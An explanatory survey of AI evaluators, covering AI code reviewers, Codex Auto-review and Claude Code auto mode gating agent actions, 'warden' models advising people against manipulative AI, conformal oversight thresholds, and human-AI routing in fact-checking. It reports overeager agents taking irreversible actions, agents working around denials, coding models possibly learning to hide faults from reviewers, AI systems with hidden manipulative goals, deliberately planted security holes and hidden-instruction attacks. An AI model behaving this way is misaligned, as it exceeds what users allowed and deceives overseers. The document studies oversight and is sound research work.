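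AI reviewers can open the file that contains a bug and still miss the bug. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had since confirmed. Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Across all the models tested, only 8% of steps involved running code. The best model, Claude Opus 5, ran code somewhat more often and found a few bugs that way. In one case it installed a development kit to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

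The reviewer sometimes needs knowledge that is not in the code. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of renaming a notification that the Codex software sends. The renamed version compiles, but a separate product that listens for the old name stops receiving the notification. Since July 2026, teams have been able to write such facts into the repository as rules for the reviewer. In OpenAI's main test, the reviewer found 98% of the required rule violations with the rules and 58.3% without them. Broad rules tended to produce needless comments, so Srikanth recommends a few narrow ones.

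### When a comment is worth making

Finding a possible fault does not settle whether to mention it, since somebody has to check every comment. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Here are three comments with invented costs, in minutes of a developer's time:

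| Comment | Chance correct | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable error in a calculation | 60% | 120 | 15 | 20 | 72 − 15 − 8 = **49** |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 95% | 2 | 3 | 20 | 1.9 − 3 − 1 = **−2.1** |
| Possible security hole | 10% | 3,000 | 60 | 20 | 300 − 60 − 18 = **222** |

The security warning is worth an hour of someone's time even though it is probably wrong, and the spelling comment is not worth making, although it is almost certainly right. For comments between these extremes, the time needed to check them matters a great deal. The comment about the calculation error takes 15 minutes to check and breaks even at a 25% chance of being correct. If checking it took an hour, it would need a 57% chance.

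The rule treats each comment separately, but developers who have seen nine mistaken security warnings may not read the tenth. OpenAI reports that engineers at the software company Datadog often ignored an earlier tool's suggestions because they found them shallow or noisy. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. It calls this setting an opinionated guess and lets each team adjust the balance with written instructions.

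A grader used in training needs the opposite balance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty. A strict grader flags 95 faulty programs and 300 sound ones, while a restrained reviewer flags 60 faulty programs and 20 sound ones. Developers using the strict grader would have to check 395 warnings, about three quarters of them false. In training, nobody has to read the warnings, and the 300 sound programs only get too little reward. The restrained reviewer would do more damage in training because it would reward the 40 faulty programs it missed, making similar faults more likely.

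Training graders can also use information that a deployed reviewer lacks, such as an exact description of the task, so they have less need to infer the developer's intent. But a model trained against a strict grader may learn to avoid every possible objection and write overly cautious or oddly stylised code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train the reviewer for developers as a separate task, and they monitor how well it grades Codex's own output.

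### What the deployment figures measure

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. As of October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

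These figures are good evidence that developers find the comments useful, but people may act on a comment that is wrong. Acting on a comment is even weaker evidence that it is correct when the code's author is an AI agent, because an author that rarely refuses suggestions would make almost any reviewer look accurate. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had GitHub's Copilot review five pull requests that contained no defects of the kind under study, three times each. The two AI models responsible for the code, Haiku and Sonnet, each made unnecessary edits after Copilot's comments in 12 of 15 runs.

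Nor do the figures reveal how many faults the reviewer missed. The 64% of Codex-written changes without a comment include sound changes and undetected faults in unknown proportions. Yang and colleagues measured recall directly, although they ran the models in GitHub's review tool rather than OpenAI's. They counted a bug as found if it appeared among a reviewer's first five comments:

| Model | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people found only after the merge |
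|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Opus 5 averaged 71.9%, at about $3 per change. Opus 4.6 averaged 47.7% five months earlier, so newer models may well do better still. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two large private repositories, where far fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff and many depended on knowledge of the project.

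### Whether checking stays cheaper than writing

OpenAI can review so many changes because reviewing code takes much less compute than writing it. To test how far this advantage goes, Trębacz and colleagues collected faults that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex look for the same faults with different limits on how much text it could generate while thinking. Even with a small fraction of the compute Codex had used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious faults, and raising the limit mostly reduced false alarms. However, recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code, which most needs automated review, than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the limit was lowered.

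The test also leaves out the most worrying faults, because it includes only those that an AI reviewer had already found and a person could recognise. OpenAI could not score anything else the new reviewer reported without more human work. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this omission matters, since every model in the table did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed. More thorough review is also expensive. Raising the effort setting of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, from low to maximum increased detection from about 36% to 57% at 23 times the cost.

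CriticGPT's critiques made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to hard programming-competition problems. McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors two solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers suspect the critiques didn't help because ChatGPT had needed a great many attempts to produce the solutions, while CriticGPT had only one attempt at each critique. A quick check may catch ordinary mistakes but miss errors that remain after a long search for a plausible solution.

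The Codex reviewer also uses the same underlying model that writes the code, so it may miss a mistake for the same reason the model made it. Codex could also learn in training to write code that gets past its own reviewer. OpenAI monitors this by comparing how often the reviewer raises issues worth acting on in AI-written and human-written changes, and so far considers it similarly effective on both. But the reviewer would find fewer issues if Codex either wrote better code or became better at hiding faults. Planting known bugs, as with CriticGPT, would distinguish these explanations more clearly.

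Using a different company's reviewer might help, but there is little evidence for this. Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026), discussing data on GitHub pull requests, reports that AI reviewers leave fewer comments on code from their own product than on code from another. This could mean they are more lenient or that they make fewer unhelpful comments. Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews from three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than combining three reviews from the same model.

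Different models can also be fooled in the same way. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, every model approved a faulty condition because a note in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. An AI agent that writes a change often writes its description too.

### Treating a clean review as a guarantee

Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault and a reviewer catches 72% of these faults. Ignoring false alarms, about 3% of the changes that pass without comment are still faulty. That is a large improvement on 10%, but if 1,000 changes pass without comment each week, about 30 of them are faulty. The rule for valuable comments doesn't account for this false reassurance, because it weighs only the benefits and drawbacks of comments the reviewer makes.

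Trębacz said in the talk that people at OpenAI were already beginning to rely on the reviewer as proof that code was safe. The company monitors how many faults get through and does not yet consider the problem prominent. It has also seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix. That is encouraging, but the count includes only faults that somebody noticed, and it would also fall if the models wrote better code.

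Human reviewers still add something if they keep reading carefully. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their collection, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5 alone. They combined the bugs Opus 5 found with those people had caught in past reviews, rather than observing such teams, so the figure holds only if people read as carefully with an AI reviewer as they did before. They also cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

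People seem to be reading less of the code. Srikanth reports that weekly pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between late 2025 and July 2026. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, estimates from an autumn 2026 sample that 19.2% of merged Codex-written changes on public GitHub were reviewed by a person other than the author. The share was 28.6% in company-owned or more popular repositories. In a broader count on the same site, only 3.5% had any recorded review, human or automated, so the exact level is uncertain. Authors may also read their agents' code without leaving a record.

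*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that made human review optional. Over five months, Codex wrote about a million lines of code for an internal product, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and keeps revising until they approve. The engineers set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. At first they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but they later wrote their standards down as rules and had agents do most of the cleanup. Lopopolo argues that merging quickly makes sense in this project because mistakes take little effort to correct, but warns against assuming that the approach will work elsewhere without similar preparation.

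OpenAI's official advice has been more cautious. When the reviewer launched in September 2025, OpenAI recommended it as an addition to human review, not a replacement, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*. In July 2026, Srikanth still called it "an additional reviewer", with tests and required approvals as the firm barriers.

AI evaluators at OpenAI can now block work as well as comment on it. In *Codex主管Tibo*, the journalist 龙玥 reports a podcast interview in which Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, called the models superhuman at reviewing code for correctness and security. An automatic security scan now checks every pull request at OpenAI and blocks any it flags. OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate evaluator, judges the individual actions of coding agents.

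Sottiaux wants people to spend their attention on what a change is for and whether it is worth making. Yang and colleagues' data partly support this division of labour. AI reviewers did better than people on severe bugs and reliability, but people were much better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. Such problems build up slowly, and Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how well a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

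## Evaluators that act while the AI is working

A proposed code change does nothing until someone merges it, so a reviewer has time to read it. But a coding agent also deletes files, contacts websites and installs software as it works, and these actions take effect at once. An evaluator can prevent harm from them only by judging each one beforehand. OpenAI's Auto-review does this in place of a person, approving or denying the agent's requests. The "warden", an experimental design from 2026, instead sends private notes to someone who is talking to an AI system and leaves the decision to them.

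### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands. It needs approval for anything else, such as most downloads. Users previously had to answer these requests themselves or switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a third option, released in April 2026, in which a second agent answers the requests. OpenAI keeps the two agents separate because training pushes the main agent to finish its task, so it may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

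OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that reads a shortened record of the session and the exact action requested. The record includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. When the reviewer denies a request, it gives a reason, and the main agent must then find a safer way to proceed or ask the user. The main agent's instructions forbid it to reach the same result by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, stop the work.

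OpenAI illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped for the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three.

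### Approval fatigue

OpenAI argues for removing these interruptions partly on safety grounds. Trębacz and colleagues point out that frustrated users switch to Full Access or write standing rules that allow too much. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which in effect lets any program run. Others approve requests without understanding them, because they lack the expertise or have stopped paying attention after many requests, which is usually called approval fatigue.

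Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a competing coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These figures alone do not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and Auto-review itself approves 99% of them. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they evidently review some things critically.

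A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Claude Code's counterpart to Auto-review, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

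Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with fatigue, although testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. None of the testers had their own files at risk, and people who did might be more careful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that fatigue makes constant approval unsafe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attacks.

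People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the seven. In a second group, a model screened the actions and asked people about only ten, including all seven. This group approved 46.1% of the seven, so fewer questions did not make people more careful, at least in a session this short.

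A third group in Yan's experiment first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Setting their own rules did not protect them, because most of the rules left the decision until the action came up.

Fatigue is probably not the only reason for the difference between the two experiments. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, whereas a coding agent often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show what the script will do, so even an alert reader cannot judge it from the prompt.

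*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how asking people to review actions more often could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until its reliability reaches 20%. When this reviewer had to judge all 125 actions in a test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions to the reviewer and allowed the rest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumed rate of tiring, which Turan did not measure in people.

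### What still gets through

Real requests that would do serious harm are rare, so OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic ones. In one test, the agent was overeager, meaning that it tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting something irreversibly. Auto-review denied 90.3% of these actions. How many would pass in practice depends on how common they are. The table assumes three different rates and applies them to a million actions, of which 72,000 would reach the reviewer at the snapshot's proportions:

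| Assumed share of harmful requests | Harmful requests | Denied | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 6–7 | 0–1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 720 | 650 | 70 |

The last row is close to the highest rate that fits the snapshot, because seven denials per 10,000 actions is 700 per million, and 650 of those would have to be correct.

Recall on real requests may well be lower. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it missed 17%. At that rate, 12 harmful requests would pass in the middle row instead of 7. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the evaluator identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave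 the agent deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

Some of these misses result from reducing interruptions. Anthropic's evaluator first applies a quick filter that is instructed to block when in doubt. On its own, this filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower check of everything the filter had blocked reduced the false alarms to 0.4%, but it also released some harmful actions, which raised the share missed to 17%.

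The two companies also disagree about what the evaluator should read. Auto-review's input includes the main agent's messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic removes both so that the agent's excuses and hostile text in files can't influence the evaluator. In Anthropic's tests, including them made the evaluator worse at catching overeager actions. But without them, the evaluator sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it.

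Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that Auto-review helps. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results, so the comparison between the companies may be out of date.

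OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. It judges only requests to leave the sandbox, an attacker can sometimes mislead it, and it is not meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### A warden that only advises

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluator that cannot block anything. They recruited 120 people online, and each made four decisions while talking to an AI system: whom to hire, what file access to give a coding assistant, which business plan to present, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI system had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two, it helped honestly.

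Some participants also had a warden, a weaker model than the one they were talking to. After each message from the AI system, the warden either sent nothing or sent the participant a note that the AI system could not see. For example, when the coding assistant asked for access to someone's entire home directory, the warden sent a note saying that a website project did not need this.

The manipulative system got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. It was 19 points for hiring, too small to rule out chance in a study of this size.

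The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI system was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person. In the investment task, it flagged honest advice to maximise expected returns as suspicious, which reinforced some people's existing wish to avoid risk. Participants still rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5.

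These false alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. Half of the conversations in the study were manipulative. If only 100 in 10,000 were, the study's averages imply that the warden would prevent 35 manipulated decisions and cause about 850 wrong ones in honest conversations. It would be worth having only if preventing a manipulated decision mattered about 24 times as much as avoiding a wrong decision in an honest conversation. If both mattered equally, about one conversation in five would have to be manipulative for the warden to be worth having. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm the warden would do, because not every decision counted as "wrong" was harmful. In the file access task, for example, people typically offered to share single files instead of a whole folder.

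Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which AI models took the place of the participants. Wardens as weak as the models they protected reduced manipulation from 34.7% to 13.5%, and wardens as strong as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. This suggests that an evaluator need not be as strong as the system it watches, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. In another simulation, manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its concern than when it sent a warning without an explanation. However, the simulated participants followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the human experiment is a better guide to the size of the effect.

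### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Every real-time evaluator needs a threshold for stepping in. Wachowiak and colleagues set theirs in words, by telling the warden not to intervene over speculative concerns. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the threshold according to how much harm occurs. Their method draws on conformal statistics, a family of techniques that can guarantee an error rate without assuming much about the data. It works like this:

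1. The main agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score every option. An option's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's scores.
3. The system takes the option with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ is the current level of caution.
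4. Someone finds out whether the action did harm. The system then changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of each adjustment.

Here is an invented example of the third step, with the chosen option in bold:

| Option | Usefulness | Penalty | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough code change | 1.0 | 0.7 | **1.0** | 0.3 | −1.8 |
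| Modest code change | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.5** | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.3** |

Suppose the target is 5% and η is 0.3. A harmful action then raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions offset the rise from one harmful action, so λ stays level only if one action in 20 does harm. If harm is more frequent, λ rises until the system always chooses the fallback, which stops the harm.

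The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Let L be the value of λ at which the fallback always wins, and λ₀ the starting value. Since λ can exceed L by at most one adjustment, after n actions

share of harmful actions ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

In the example, L is 3. If that is high enough in every situation and λ starts at 0, the last term is 11/n. The guarantee then allows up to 16% of the first 100 actions to be harmful, but only up to 6.1% of the first 1,000.

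The formula holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires a fallback that never does harm, and overseers whose scores for every other option differ at least slightly from their scores for the fallback. Someone must also find out whether each action did harm, which is the hardest condition to meet when people cannot check the outputs. The effect of delays and random errors in this feedback shrinks over time, but the effect of consistently missing harm does not. If nobody recognises a security hole, the system counts the change as harmless and lowers λ.

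Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. With 50% probability, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to insert a security hole in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch served as the fallback. A weaker model then scored each patch in ten separate runs, each with access to only the patch and four random files from the project.

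| Target rate of planted holes | Chosen patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates came close to the targets, but this is weak evidence of the overseers' skill, because the method adjusts λ to meet the target. A system could have ignored the overseers and used the thorough patch on a random 9% of problems and the fallback on the rest. According to the table, it would also have let through planted holes on about 5% of problems, and it would have solved about 13.5%, compared with the method's 14.3%. The overseers were apparently not very good at telling good patches from sabotaged ones.

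The method did adapt well to change. In a further test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, the rate of planted holes during that period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote whose threshold also adjusted itself. The method also reduced performance less in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a 15% target, avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as many points as before.

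This kind of guarantee suits Auto-review better than a warden, because Auto-review can deny a request, which is usually a safe fallback, while a warden gives a warning that the person can ignore. Even for Auto-review, a guaranteed long-run rate offers little protection against a rare disaster, because the method becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati recommend combining it with separate monitoring for such cases.

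### What the person still knows

Someone with a warden reads the whole conversation, sees the reasons for each warning and makes the decision. They may still give the wrong adviser too much weight, but they know what the advisers disagree about.

Auto-review users learn of a problem mainly when the agent stops, which happened three times in the snapshot. They can open a list of up to ten recent denials and allow a single retry, which the reviewer may deny again. Codex also saves a record of each session, but approved requests go ahead without the user having to read them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners understood agents mostly through what they could see and review, such as changes and logs, and were much less sure what happened out of their view.

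Feeling in control does not replace this knowledge. Yan's participants felt equally in control in all three groups, but those who had written their own rules let through more overreaching actions than the others.

Manual approval may not leave people much better informed. The user sees all 720 requests, but someone who approves nearly everything by habit learns little from them, though they may lose some practice by handing the task over. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, so asking them to approve the plan and leaving the commands to an evaluator might make better use of their attention. The evaluator would still need to check the commands, because an agent can go too far while carrying out an approved plan.

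## Fact-checking with an AI rater and human raters

In routing, an AI evaluator decides the items it is confident about and people decide the rest, whereas auto-review makes nearly every decision itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing by having an AI rater and several hundred paid raters check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI rater was more accurate than the people overall but less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about, so the two together did better than either alone, a result researchers call complementarity.

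The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

### How the AI rater reaches a verdict

The AI rater is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, which Google DeepMind fine-tuned on fact-checks that people had written. The paper illustrates its work with a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C:

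1. The AI rater splits the sentence into factual claims. Here, one claim is that strawberries contain vitamin C, and the other is that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotes and lists them with links. A program checks that each quote appears word for word in the search results.
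4. It explains what the evidence implies for each claim and gives the claim a verdict.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

The model can reach different verdicts on different runs, so Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence. They discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 per sentence on average, and took the most common verdict among those. The AI rater's confidence is the share of the remaining outputs that agree with this verdict. If 30 out of 33 agree, the confidence is 0.91. It is always at least 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

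Agreement between runs does not guarantee a correct verdict, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Routing requires good calibration, meaning that verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, for example, are right about 80% of the time. The AI rater was fairly well calibrated on these sentences.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking. These raters could search the web but had no AI assistance. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received five or six ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time (the paper gives 84.7% elsewhere). The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the AI rater because it always gave a verdict, while people could answer "can't confidently assess", which counted as wrong.

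The AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. For these, the researchers used the human majority's verdict, and for the other 1,638 they kept the AI rater's. The approximate number of correct verdicts follows from the paper's percentages:

| | 1,638 confident sentences | 280 uncertain sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 1,513 | 169 (60.5%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
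| AI rater with people | 1,513 | 200 (71.3%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

In general, the benefit of routing is

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI rater's accuracy on them)

Here that is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. People also need to rate only about 15% of the sentences.

The gain is possible because the 280 uncertain sentences gave the AI rater more trouble than they gave people. The human majority was less accurate on them than on the full set, but the AI rater's accuracy fell much further, from 92% on the confident sentences to 60.5%.

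Routing cannot correct mistakes that the AI rater makes with confidence. According to the table, about 125 of its 236 errors were in sentences that would never reach a person. Even if people judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would rise to only 93.5%. A higher threshold would send more of these errors to people, but it would also send them many sentences that the AI rater judges better than they do. If the AI rater is well calibrated, a sentence should go to people only when the rater's confidence is below their accuracy on sentences of that kind. In this study, a range of thresholds below 0.74 gave better results than the AI rater alone.

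Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones. Routing again beat the AI rater when they later collected new human ratings and kept the same threshold, but the sentences were the same.

### What to show the raters

People judge the uncertain sentences better than the AI rater does, but its work might still help them. Its searches may have found the right page even when its verdict is wrong. But a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict could persuade someone who would have judged the sentence correctly without it.

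The researchers formed ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no assistance. Eight saw different parts of the AI rater's output, such as its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

Jain and colleagues then looked for two kinds of mistake. Under-reliance occurs when a rater gives the wrong verdict although the AI rater was right. They measured over-reliance on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong, by checking whether raters with assistance did worse than raters without it. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences:

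| What raters saw | Where the AI rater was right | Where the AI rater was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed cases | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

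(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Showing raters the evidence made them more accurate when the AI rater was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when it was right, but made raters less accurate than a coin toss when it was wrong. Also showing a confidence score did not prevent this. Even a verdict with only a confidence score led to over-reliance, though the effect of a verdict alone was small enough to be due to chance. All these raters had seen warnings that the AI system's output could be misleading.

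The strawberry example suggests why quotes are safer than explanations. The AI rater's explanation compares the 40 mg of vitamin C that an adult needs each day with the 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries and calls the claim accurate. But it leaves out the usual range of 5 to 50 mg given in one of the quotes the rater selected. The claim may still be fair, but a person who reads only the explanation will not learn that the sources disagree.

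Showing raters the two opposed cases neither helped nor hurt their fact-checking. This was a weak test of debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as with any other display, which some of them may have ignored.

The evidence display's advantage is also uncertain. It was the only display that clearly improved accuracy over no assistance (p = 0.023), but with nine displays compared, a result this strong could appear by chance up to about one time in five. It was also not clearly better than most other displays.

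A similar pattern in an earlier experiment makes this result more believable. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge difficult claims with different kinds of help. Explanations from ChatGPT raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, and passages from Wikipedia raised it to 73%. When the explanation was wrong, however, people who read it scored 35%, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people with passages. People shown both the passages and the wrong explanation scored 43%. Explanations saved time (about one minute per claim instead of two and a half), but people spent no longer on wrong explanations than on right ones.

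The best display also depends on which sentences people receive. If the accuracy rates in the table held for other sentences, people would be more accurate with the full display than with the evidence display only where the AI rater was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI rater alone would be more accurate than people with either display, so the full display would be the best choice only between those two figures. This fits a later test in which Jain and colleagues varied the display by confidence level and found no improvement over using a single display.

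### When raters gain experience

The researchers next collected more ratings per sentence with the evidence display to take majority verdicts, and invited all previous participants. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters scored 75.1% and the majority 84.5%. Routing these sentences to the assisted majority adds 280/1,918 × (84.5 − 60.5), or 3.5 percentage points, to overall accuracy, and the paper reports a total of 91.3%.

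This is two points better than routing to people without assistance, but the evidence may not account for the whole gain. The 89.3% came from the first round of ratings, and many raters had practised by the later round. The ten-group experiment is a fairer comparison because all its groups worked during the same period. In that experiment, evidence improved individual accuracy by 6 points on the 280 sentences, which amounts to only about 0.9 points on the full set.

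A third wave of ratings showed how much practice mattered. Without assistance, individual raters now scored 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the uncertain sentences, they scored 74.1%, slightly higher than the evidence group in the ten-group experiment. The evidence display no longer made a clear difference, and the full display with confidence reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. The totals after routing, all with majority verdicts, were:

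| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| First wave, no assistance | 89.3% |
| Later raters with evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no assistance | 90.3% |
| Third wave with evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Third wave with the same display and confidence | 88.9% |

The third wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which may explain why its totals are below 91.3%. But within that wave, evidence added only 0.2 points. Practised raters may have become good enough at searching to find similar evidence themselves.

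Paying for accuracy had a smaller effect. In a side experiment, raters received a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among raters without assistance, accuracy on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but overall accuracy barely changed. The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts in the full display. When both groups could earn the bonus, raters given evidence no longer did clearly better than raters without assistance. These results and those from the third wave suggest that help designed for casual raters may be of little use to skilled or motivated ones.

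Routing still worked with practised raters, even when they saw the least helpful display. A team that uses routing could therefore start without giving its raters AI assistance, and add some only if a test with its current raters shows a benefit. It would need to repeat that test as its raters and AI evaluator improve.

### Designing feedback that people can check

The AI rater gives structured feedback, with separate claims, quotes, explanations and verdicts. The verdicts may be all that matters for training a model, but the structure also makes it possible to show human raters what the AI rater's searches found without revealing its verdicts.

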